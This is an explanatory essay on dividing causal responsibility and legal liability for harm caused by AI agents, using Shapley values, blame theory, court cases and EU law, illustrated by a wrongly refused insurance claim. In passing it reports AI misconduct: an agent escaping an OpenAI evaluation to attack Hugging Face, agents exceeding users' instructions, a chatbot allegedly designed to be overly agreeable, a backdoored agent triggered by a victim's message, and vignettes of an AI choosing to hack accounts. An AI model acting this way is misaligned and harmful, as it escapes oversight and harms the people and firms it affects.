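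Halpern wrote that he knew of no convincing way to argue that any one definition is right, and that the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful. But the choice of definition can greatly change the degrees of responsibility. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) tested the narrower version on a simulated card game and corrected two problems with it. The largest total change in the players' degrees of responsibility after the corrections ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the measure. An auditor who reports a degree of responsibility should therefore state the definition and the list of variables used to calculate it.

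### Dividing an effect with Shapley values

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members, does produce shares that add up to the total. Each member's share is the average change in the total when that member joins the group, taken over every possible order of joining.

Shah applied it to an artificial agent failure in which harm occurs only if two steps both go wrong. In the recorded run, both did. Suppose that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent chooses again, which fits the total that Shah gives. The chance of harm then depends on which steps the tester keeps as they were:

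| Steps kept as recorded | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| One | 0.3 |
| Both | 1 |

Keeping both steps raises the chance of harm from 0.09 to 1, so there is an effect of 0.91 to divide. If a step comes first in the order, it raises the chance from 0.09 to 0.3, a contribution of 0.21. If it comes second, it raises the chance from 0.3 to 1, a contribution of 0.7. Its Shapley value is the average,

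(0.21 + 0.7) ÷ 2 = 0.455.

The other step gets the same, and the two add up to 0.91. Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 from repeated runs. Testing one step at a time, while keeping the other as recorded, would have given each 0.7, or 1.4 in total.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, show that shares calculated this way reflect what each agent contributed, and that an agent's share doesn't fall when its influence grows. Legal scholars have also considered the method for dividing compensation. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) describes work by Ferey and Dehez, who found that Shapley values gave reasonable results in cases where the damage one party does depends on what earlier parties did.

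The exact calculation requires much more computation as the number of steps grows. A run with 20 steps has more than a million combinations of steps to keep or re-draw (2^20), and each needs many replays, so software tries only a sample of the possible orders.

### When removing one agent changes little

Responsibility is also hard to divide when several agents can do the same harmful thing. Suppose three agents at a company can each send the same fraudulent payment, and if one doesn't, another will. Removing any one of them hardly changes the outcome. Sardianos and colleagues call it "attribution laundering" when someone spreads a harmful act across interchangeable agents so that none of them is a but-for cause.

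They propose a measure, the synergy residual, that makes this pattern visible:

residual = (joint effect − sum of single effects) ÷ joint effect.

The joint effect is how much the probability of harm falls when the investigator removes all the agents. A single effect is how much it falls when the investigator removes one agent and leaves the others free to compensate. If the joint effect is 0.9 and the single effects are 0.05, 0.05 and 0, the residual is

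(0.9 − 0.1) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.89.

A value this high means that removing the agents one at a time prevents very little of the harm that removing them all would prevent. No single agent was decisive, so the investigator should examine the combination. Here, that means finding out who gave three agents authority to send the same payment, and why.

If the three agents had instead worked in sequence, and removing any one of them would have lowered the probability of harm by 0.9, the residual would be (0.9 − 2.7) ÷ 0.9 = −2. A negative value indicates that each of several agents could have prevented the harm on its own.

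Sardianos and colleagues warn against reading 0.89 as meaning that the combination bears 89% of the responsibility and the individual agents 11%, and they would report Shapley values alongside the residual. They acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the measure. Companies often run duplicate agents so that a service keeps working when one fails, and such a system can produce a high residual even though nobody meant to hide anything.

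### How the measures compare with human judgment

These formulas would be more persuasive if they matched how people judge responsibility. Sardianos and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Saxena and colleagues, which found that no formal measure of causal attribution consistently matched people's judgments. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) concludes on theoretical grounds that no single method is best, because some desirable properties conflict.

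But human judgments are not a very stable standard either. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) had already extended Chockler and Halpern's approach to study how people assign responsibility for joint outcomes. In newer experiments, Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants short stories about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. The participants rated each party from 0 to 100:

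| Story | User as a cause | AI as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 |
| The user orders the hacking | 82 | 62 |

Carro and Lagnado then described the AI in the first story as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user's actions were the same. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests also lowered the user's rating but barely affected the AI's.

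The stories were fictional and the participants had no stake in them, but the result should still worry anyone who writes an audit report, because drawing the insurer's agent as one box or as five could change how much readers blame the employee. The result also means that a measure of responsibility isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with people's judgments, because those judgments change when the same events are described differently.

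### From causing harm to deserving blame

Part of the confusion comes from the word "responsible". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of it, which apply to the refused claim as follows:

| Sense | Meaning | In the refused claim |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Helped to bring the outcome about | The old policy, the agent, the approval and perhaps the ambiguous answer |
| Role | Has duties that come with a position | Whoever maintained the archive had to remove expired policies |
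| Liability | Has to pay or accept a penalty | Depends on the contract and the law |
| Capacity | Can understand, reason and control their own conduct | The employee and the claimant can, while for the agent it is disputed |

Porter and colleagues adapt this list for AI. They leave out capacity, which they take for granted in people, and add moral responsibility. In their account, someone normally has to be a cause of a harm to be liable or morally responsible for it, but being a cause isn't enough. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also draws on psychology to distinguish blame from responsibility, since mitigating facts can reduce blame even when responsibility remains.

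People confuse these senses so readily that some organisations avoid the word "cause". Porter and colleagues quote NHS England guidance that advises investigators of patient safety incidents not to use it, because people associate it with blame and liability. They object that investigators can't explain how an injury happened without talking about causes. They suggest keeping the word and saying plainly that it doesn't imply blame, which seems more useful to an auditor.

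An innocent party can be a cause of harm. Du and Chen give the example of a malicious agent that behaves well unless it receives a message from a chosen victim, in which case it issues a harmful command. The victim's message is a but-for cause of the harm, and an honest replay will confirm this, but the victim has done nothing wrong. Audita therefore reports separately whether each party had a duty, whether it broke that duty, and whether the breach made a difference. This also allows it to report that a party was careless but did not cause the harm.

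When Du and Chen kept the causal facts of their incidents the same and changed only the rules that the agents were supposed to follow, the finding on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. They also report that Audita had a lower error than Shapley values (about 0.16 against 0.22) at assigning responsibility in a team of agents solving mathematics problems. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the correct answers came from the same duty-based definition that Audita uses. Shapley values were more accurate even by this standard on the smallest model they tested.

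What people knew also affects how much blame they deserve. Chockler and Halpern define a "degree of blame" as the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

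The employee's degree of blame depends on whether the auditor calculates it from what the employee knew or from what the employee should have known. Suppose that 1% of the agent's drafts are wrong and that a wrong refusal goes out only if an employee approves it. An employee who knows nothing else about a draft has a degree of blame of 0.01 for approving it. But someone who had read this form and the current policy might have put the chance of a mistake at 70%, which gives a degree of blame of 0.7. Chockler and Halpern note that courts may care more about what a person should have known. They don't present degree of blame as a measure of moral blame, because it leaves out intentions and available alternatives.

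### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know about it and control it to some extent. A manufacturer can't fully predict what a machine will do once it has learned from experience, and an operator can't fully control it. When such a machine does harm, it may not be fair to hold anyone responsible.

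One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk without foreseeing exactly how it will turn out. The software company couldn't have predicted this refusal, but it could easily have foreseen that some customers would have expired documents in their archives. This reply is convincing when the risk was obvious, but less so when a developer took every reasonable precaution and the system still failed in a way nobody had imagined. Even then, society can compensate the people harmed, as it can after ordinary accidents that are nobody's fault.

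Another reply is that such gaps can arise without AI. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) discusses three factories whose pollution can kill the fish in a river. If the factories act at the same time, none of them is ever responsible under a definition based on what each could have prevented alone. Choosing in turn still leaves some gaps, but the paper describes simultaneous choice as probably the worst arrangement for anyone who wants to hold individuals responsible. The same gaps can arise when the factories' managers are people with full control over what their own factory does, so better rules about who decides, and when, may close part of the gap without any change to the technology.

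Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are several responsibility gaps, which concern blame, the duty to explain, public accountability and the duty to prevent harm. Separating them helps with the refused claim because they don't all have the same remedy. The insurer can explain the refusal and fix its archive even if nobody deserves moral blame.

Carro and Lagnado found little sign of a responsibility gap in people's judgments. Their participants considered the developer a strong cause of the hacking even when the AI had chosen the method itself. Matthias, however, was asking whether it would be fair to hold anyone responsible, so this finding doesn't refute him. People's willingness to blame someone could even make the problem worse if they blame the wrong person.

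### The moral crumple zone

Companies often try to close the gap by having a person supervise the system. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns that this person may be blamed for failures they had little control over. Elish compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In this comparison, the operator takes the blame and protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

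One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and the tank they used to estimate it stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had also ignored a recurring problem with blocked filters. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline attributing the accident primarily to human error.

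Elish opens her paper with the Uber crash in Tempe. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin describes the driver as a "liability sponge" for failures in the system's design and argues that her distraction was partly a predictable result of a job of passive monitoring.

The description only partly fits the driver. Given the NTSB's findings, she had some control over the outcome and a clear duty to use it. But Uber had chosen to make a single operator the main safeguard, so she can deserve some of the blame but not all of it.

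Htin sees the same pattern among social workers who use software to predict which children are at risk. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a child comes to harm, but also blame them if they follow it and it discriminates.

The employee who approved the refusal may be in a similar position. If the insurer expects each employee to approve 2,000 drafts in an eight-hour day, the employee has about 14 seconds per draft, so a 12-second approval is roughly what the insurer asked for. If it expects 40, the employee has 12 minutes per draft, and a 12-second approval looks careless. The auditor should find out the workload before criticising the employee.

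### Whether a model can be morally responsible

The agent drafted the refusal, so blaming it may seem natural. In Carro and Lagnado's first study, participants blamed the AI more than the user, with average ratings of 78 and 45 out of 100.

According to Porter and colleagues, the standard view among philosophers is that AI systems aren't moral agents because they lack something that moral agency requires. Depending on the philosopher, this is consciousness, the ability to feel, understanding, or the capacity to act for reasons of one's own. The argument from understanding is harder to make now than in 2023, when Porter and colleagues wrote, because models have become much better at applying rules to unfamiliar cases. This improvement is much weaker evidence that a model is conscious or can act for reasons of its own.

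Defenders of artificial moral agency reply that behaviour matters more than inner experience. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that a system could count as a moral agent if it interacts with its surroundings, acts without direct prompting and adapts its own rules, whether or not it has a mind. But they did not call such a system morally responsible, and neither do most others who defend the idea. Someone who wanted to go further could point out that a present-day agent can state a rule, recognise that it has broken it, and often do better after a correction, which is roughly what people expect of one another.

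Another argument for holding models responsible compares them to companies. Many people consider a company morally responsible for its actions, although it has no consciousness apart from that of its staff. Porter and colleagues admit that it would be inconsistent to excuse companies from a requirement they apply to AI. They resolve this by treating a company's moral agency as the combined agency of its members, who can understand and choose, whereas a model has no such members. Some philosophers think a company can make decisions that don't reduce to those of its members, and for them the comparison with AI remains a problem.

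Blaming a model also has practical problems. A model owns nothing, so it can't pay compensation. Retraining may prevent the next mistake, but it works whether or not the model deserved blame, just as new brakes improve a car. It is also unclear what to blame, since the run that refused the claim ended within seconds and thousands of other companies may use the same model. Porter and colleagues add that companies and individuals could use talk of a responsible machine to escape responsibility themselves.

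The responsibility gap is a poor reason to blame the model, because a model doesn't gain the capacities that blame requires just because no one else can be blamed. On present evidence, the case against holding models morally responsible is stronger, though it depends on unresolved questions about consciousness. An auditor can recommend a correction to the agent, or identify the people who should have prevented the refusal, without answering those questions.

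### Responsibility for the refused claim

The auditor could test the old policy and the ambiguous answer together. Suppose that 50 replays of each combination give these refusal rates, two of which come from the earlier replays:

| | Ambiguous answer | Clear answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 policy | 92% | 20% |
| Current policy | 6% | 2% |

Together, the two problems raise the refusal rate by 90 percentage points, from 2% to 92%. The old policy adds 18 points when the claimant's answer is clear and 86 when it is ambiguous, so its Shapley value is the average, 52. The ambiguous answer adds 4 points under the current policy and 72 under the old one, so its Shapley value is 38. By this measure, the claimant's answer accounts for 38 ÷ 90, or about 42%, of the increase.

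Reducing the claimant's payment by 42% would be unfair. The claimant filled in a form that the insurer had written, and nobody asked what the answer meant. If the question was badly worded, the claimant may deserve no blame. The auditor would reach a different view if the claimant had made the answer vague to hide something.

The insurer had the clearest duty because it controlled the archive, knew when its policies expired, and decided how much time employees had to check drafts. Its share of the blame would be larger if earlier complaints had revealed the outdated document, and smaller if the software company had assured it that the agent ignored expired policies.

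The software company's share of the blame depends mostly on the replay with the expiry date added. If the agent still refuses the claim, the company sold a claims agent that disregards dates, which ordinary testing should have revealed. Otherwise, the company deserves more of the blame if its own search tool removed the date, and the insurer deserves more if it stored the document without one.

The employee's review was the last chance to stop the refusal. If sending the draft back would have prevented the refusal, the approval has a degree of responsibility of 1, however little time the employee had. The employee's share of the blame, though, depends on whether the form was on the screen, how many drafts were waiting, and what happened to colleagues who took longer.

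## Who is legally liable: the model, its developer, the deployer or the user

The claimant can't sue the AI agent that drafted the refusal. A defendant has to be a legal person, meaning a human being or a body such as a company that can own property and appear in court. AI models don't currently have that status, and they have no money to pay compensation. The claimant therefore has to find a person or company that is liable for what the model did.

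### Proposals to make AI a legal person

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Supporters of such ideas point out that a company is also an artificial person. If each AI system had to be registered and insured, a victim could sue the system without first finding out whether the developer or the deployer was at fault.

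The main objection to legal personhood for AI is that a company could make a risky system a separate legal entity with very little money. Victims could then recover only what that entity held. Requiring companies to insure their AI systems would protect victims just as well without creating such an entity. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against AI personhood in 2018, and the European Parliament rejected it in 2020. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws ruling it out.

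A company might still try to escape liability by arguing that its AI acted independently. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page of the airline's website contradicted this. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. A tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called the argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it in February 2024. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and owed Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation, so nobody had to reconstruct what the chatbot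 had told him. The tribunal's reasoning is hard to fault, but it handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts.

AB 316, a California statute in force since 1 January 2026, similarly bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still dispute that the system caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or point to someone else's fault. An auditor's finding that an agent acted without instructions therefore remains relevant, because it may help show what the company could have foreseen.

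### What the claimant has to prove

The same facts can support several legal claims, each requiring different evidence:

| Claim | Usual defendant | What the claimant has to prove | Audit finding that helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective product | Developer | The product was unsafe and caused the harm | Replays in which the fault recurs |
| Negligence | Developer, deployer or user | The defendant failed to take reasonable care, which caused the harm | What the defendant knew, and which precautions would have worked |
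| Breach of contract | Deployer | The deployer broke a promise | Whether the decision was right under the contract |
| Discrimination | Deployer, sometimes the developer | A protected group was treated worse, or fared worse without justification | A comparison across many people's cases |

American courts sometimes assess reasonable care with the Learned Hand formula, named after the judge who proposed it. As Htin explains, a party is negligent if it didn't take a precaution for which

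B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose an insurer decides 100,000 claims a year and wrongly refuses 100 of them, worth 4,000 euros each, because its agent used expired policies. The expected loss is 400,000 euros a year. If an automatic date check would prevent these errors for 20,000 euros a year, the insurer is negligent not to have one. Having a second employee spend ten minutes on every claim, at 36 euros an hour, would cost 600,000 euros. The formula wouldn't require that, unless the extra review also caught enough other mistakes or the wrong refusals also made people ill.

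B, the burden of taking precautions, can be hard to estimate for AI. In Htin's example, a hospital uses a model to find tumours from patterns that doctors can't see, so it is unclear how a doctor could check the answer. Htin suggests presuming that a developer was negligent when its system causes unexplained harm, unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Texas already protects developers that follow such standards. But a developer could fully follow a general standard and still sell a claims agent that ignores dates, so an auditor's replays would be better evidence of whether that agent was safe to use.

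### Suing the developer in the United States

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how responsibility can be divided between a developer and a user. In 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car drove through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury found that Tesla had sold a car with a defective design and failed to warn of its dangers. The jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to the driver.

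The jury set compensation at 129 million dollars. Tesla's share was

0.33 × 129 ≈ 42.6 million dollars,

and the jury added 200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about 243 million. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla had said it would appeal. Tesla had also said that it didn't have key data from the crash, until a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer. Without outside access to the car, the jury might have decided the case on a much thinner record.

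It is less clear that a chatbot counts as a "product" under product liability law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. She allowed product liability claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not about the ideas expressed in it. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

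The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI replied that he had misused the product, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The logs can show what the chatbot wrote, and replays could test whether a different design would have produced safer replies. Neither can show what he would have done after reading those replies, so a court has to judge that from evidence about his life.

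OpenAI now faces dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida sued the company in June 2026 and British Columbia in September. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own state courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and of misleading people about its safety. They want changes to the product, civil penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless someone can show that the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI has pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users.

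*Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (Associated Press, 2026) explains that the suits rely on consumer protection laws. Such laws generally let a state act against deceptive claims without proving that the product caused a particular person's death. The most useful evidence would therefore be the company's internal test results, compared with its public statements at the time. This approach has already won $942 million from Meta.

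### The EU's new product liability rules

EU law on defective products doesn't require the victim to prove carelessness. The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985 and settles a long dispute by treating software as a product, including AI systems that customers only use over the internet. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that puts its own name on someone else's system. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) highlights this as a risk for businesses that resell agents.

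The new rules cover products that first go on sale or into use after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older systems stay under the 1985 rules unless an update, or the system's own continued learning, substantially modifies them. Member states must pass national laws to apply the new rules, and some are late. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. An individual generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so Austrian victims may have to wait for the national law.

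A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Poor performance alone doesn't make it defective. A better later version doesn't prove that an earlier one was defective, so an auditor can't establish a defect just by showing that the newest model handles the case correctly. But a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer must also allow for foreseeable human weaknesses, including lapses of concentration.

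The directive covers only some kinds of harm to individuals:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and physical injury | Purely financial loss |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Discrimination or invasion of privacy alone |
| Damage to property, unless used only for work | Damage to the defective product itself |
| Loss of data not used for work | Loss of data used for work, even partly |

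It does cover financial losses that result from a covered harm, such as the income someone loses when an AI system's mistake injures them and they can't work. It doesn't cover losses from a mistake that causes only financial harm.

A victim normally has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. Once the victim has shown that the claim is plausible, a court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The request has to be necessary and proportionate. The court can keep trade secrets confidential and require the company to present technical evidence in an understandable form. The company can also request evidence from the victim.

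In some situations, the court presumes part of the case unless the company proves otherwise:

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| A defect | The company fails to disclose evidence as required |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm |
| A defect | The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use |
| A causal link | The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect |
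| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, often because of technical complexity, and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely |

A missing log can trigger the presumption about safety rules if the law required the product to be able to keep that log. This will matter more when the AI Act's logging duties start to apply.

The presumption for complex cases matters most for AI. The recitals, which explain the directive's aims, mention victims who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. A court must presume the link if the system is too complex for the victim to explain and the victim shows that the link is likely. Htin mentions only the first condition. The directive doesn't define "likely" numerically, but the recitals contrast it with the high degree of probability that national courts often require. An auditor's report that puts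 the probability of a defect at 60% might therefore be enough in a country where courts would ordinarily require much more.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it came from software or updates still under the manufacturer's control. This partly answers Htin's objection that liability without fault suits fixed products better than AI systems that keep changing. A manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can restrict this. Htin is also concerned that liability without fault acts as a tax on innovation and could stifle open-source development, and this concern has some merit. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial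 product is liable for its defects.

If several manufacturers are liable for the same harm, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. Someone else's mistake doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability, although the victim's own carelessness can. Under these rules, Tesla would have owed the victims in its case the whole compensation, despite the driver's 67% share of responsibility, and could have tried to recover some of it from the driver under national law. But the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, which made up most of the American award.

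How the directive applies to harmful text from a chatbot is still uncertain. The directive says that information isn't a product, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held under the old rules that wrong health advice in a newspaper didn't make the newspaper defective. A chatbot's developer could rely on that ruling, but a victim could reply that the chatbot's software produced the advice and that its design was unsafe. The victim's argument seems stronger, particularly if replays show that the system often gives dangerous advice to people in distress.

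### Suing the deployer

A deployer often has a contract with the affected person, as the insurer does with the claimant. That makes it the easiest party to sue, because the person usually needs to prove only what the deployer promised and that it broke the promise. The deployer is generally also liable for mistakes its employees make at work.

The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023 over nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the insurer used the estimates to cut off payments, overriding the patients' doctors, and pressed staff to keep stays within 1% of the software's prediction. UnitedHealth maintains that the tool only guides care and doesn't decide coverage. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. He let the claims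 for breach of contract and bad faith proceed because, under the policy documents, clinical staff and doctors were to make the decisions. The case then moved to the exchange of evidence. The ruling makes it important to establish who made the decisions. That requires records of how long reviewers spent, what they could see and how often they disagreed with the software, like the insurer's approval log in the refused claim.

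The complaint also alleges that the software has a 90% error rate, because patients won over 90% of their appeals. But according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so their success rate is poor evidence about the other refusals. The contract claim doesn't depend on the 90% figure, because a promise that a doctor would decide can be broken even if the software was usually right.

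Discrimination law can make the company that supplied the software liable as well as the deployer. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and received no offers. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied, which suggested that no human had read the application. Workday argued that it wasn't the employer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that Workday could still be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given its software part of the job of choosing whom to reject. "Agent" here means someone who acts on another's behalf, and it refers to the company, not the software.

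In May 2025 the judge allowed the age discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the country. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. These rulings decided who could sue and on what theory, but not whether the software discriminates. To prove that it does, the applicants need to compare large groups, because an explanation of a single rejection can't show a difference in rates between groups. For example, the software might put forward 5% of older applicants and 10% of equally qualified younger ones.

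### Suing the user, and the banks' new terms

If the user is an employee, the employer usually pays the damages. Drivers and other people who use AI for themselves don't have that protection. A user who deliberately causes harm with an AI system can be liable, just as they could be with any other tool.

A user can also suffer the loss, for example when a personal AI agent sends money to the wrong account. In agency law, a customer isn't always bound when a human agent exceeds their instructions, and the outcome depends partly on whether the customer made the agent appear to have the authority. Software isn't an agent in this legal sense, but banks can specify by contract who bears the loss.

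J.P. Morgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (updated March 2026) treats anything an AI agent does with a customer's login details as if the customer had done it "personally". The customer is responsible even if the agent misinterprets an instruction or exceeds its authority. The customer must monitor the agent, and the bank has no duty to check whether the agent's instructions are valid. The agreement presumes the bank's records of instructions are accurate and makes them binding unless there is an obvious error.

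Under these terms, the bank could avoid paying even if a customer's trace proved that the agent disobeyed a clear instruction. The trace might support a claim against the agent's developer, but the developer's contract may limit its liability too. The bank applies much the same rule to a person who has the customer's password, so it isn't unusually harsh on customers with AI agents. The terms also leave in place any legal duty the bank has to act in good faith and with reasonable care.

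Contracts can't override some consumer protections, such as the US federal limit on what customers lose through unauthorised electronic transfers. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it access to the account and hadn't told the bank that this person was no longer authorised. The law was written for people, and it isn't settled how it applies to software. Banks in the EU generally have to refund unauthorised payments, but it is similarly unclear whether a payment counts as unauthorised when an agent exceeds its instructions.

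In October 2026 JPMorgan went further and began blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts, citing security risks (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). The terms still matter for any agent that gets through. Wells Fargo's new terms, in force since 24 November, make customers responsible for what their agents do, including mistakes. Several large American banks have tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants (Colliander, 2026, *Bankerna*).

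Under the EU's product liability directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. But as ActuIA points out, the directive doesn't cover lost money, so it wouldn't help a customer whose agent emptied an account.

### The EU dispute over AI liability

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over some of the losses that product liability leaves out. It covered claims based on fault, including claims against deployers. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a company's fault had led to the AI system's output, or to its failure to produce one. People refused a job or a loan could have benefited, because they often have no contract to rely on and no access to the logs. The Commission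 withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

The European Parliament argued over the withdrawal on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called it "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people would blame the manufacturer. She wants a new law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had also said repeatedly at a summit in Dublin that the Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents.

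The AI Act lets regulators set conditions and impose fines, but it doesn't give victims a general right to compensation. Kokalari's argument therefore answers people who want more prevention better than it answers those who want compensation. A better reason to wait is that the product liability directive hasn't been tested, and courts may find ways to apply it to many AI cases.

Harm during testing is a clearer gap in the directive. In one of the incidents behind the debate, an OpenAI agent escaped from one of OpenAI's evaluations and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face couldn't claim under the directive because only individuals can. Even an individual might fail if the agent had never been placed on the EU market or put into service there. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Until there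 is such a law, victims have to rely on national negligence rules, which vary a good deal.

### The refused claim under EU law

Suppose the auditor has found that the current policy covers the treatment. The claimant waited for the insurer's money, became sicker and couldn't work for several months, losing 30,000 euros in income. The possible claims are:

| Claim | Against | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
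| 4,000 euros under the policy | Insurer | Succeeds |
| 4,000 euros for a defective product | Software company | Fails, because the loss is purely financial |
| 30,000 euros for a defective product | Software company | Possible but difficult |
| 30,000 euros for breach of contract or negligence | Insurer | Depends on national law |
| Compensation for an unlawful automated decision | Insurer | Possible, if the decision caused actual damage |
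| Compensation for discrimination | Insurer | Fails without evidence about other claimants |

The claim under the policy is by far the simplest. The claimant only has to show that the policy covered the treatment, and the auditor's replays are not relevant to that.

The lost income could fall within the product liability directive because it results from an injury to the claimant's health. The claimant would need a doctor to confirm that the delay made the illness worse, and evidence that a defect in the agent probably caused the delay. The replays showed at least a 93% probability that the refusal depended on the outdated policy. But the policy document is the insurer's information, so this doesn't prove a defect in the software. The replay with a visible expiry date would be better evidence, because continued refusals there would point to the agent itself. If the refusals stop and the insurer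 had stored the document without a date, the software company has a much better defence.

The software company would also argue that a claims agent isn't a safety product, and that one that reads policies badly is merely unfit for its purpose. The claimant could reply that people may reasonably expect software that decides on medical claims not to delay their treatment by mistake. It is hard to predict which argument a court would accept. The employee's 12-second approval wouldn't reduce the software company's liability, but the ambiguous answer might if the claimant had been careless. If the agent was on the market by 9 December 2026 and hasn't been substantially modified since, the old rules apply, and it is uncertain whether software counts as a product under them.

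It may be easier to claim the 30,000 euros from the insurer, which had a duty to handle the claim properly. National laws differ on whether an insurer must pay for the consequences of a late payment, and on whether someone can sue in negligence for purely financial loss. French law allows such claims in principle, while German law generally doesn't unless the defendant broke a law meant to protect the victim or acted deliberately and immorally.

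If the approval was only a formality, the claimant can also seek compensation under the GDPR for an unlawful automated decision. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that the person must have suffered damage, but that the damage doesn't have to be serious. Distress can count as damage. The most important evidence would be about the approval, such as how long it took and what was on the screen.

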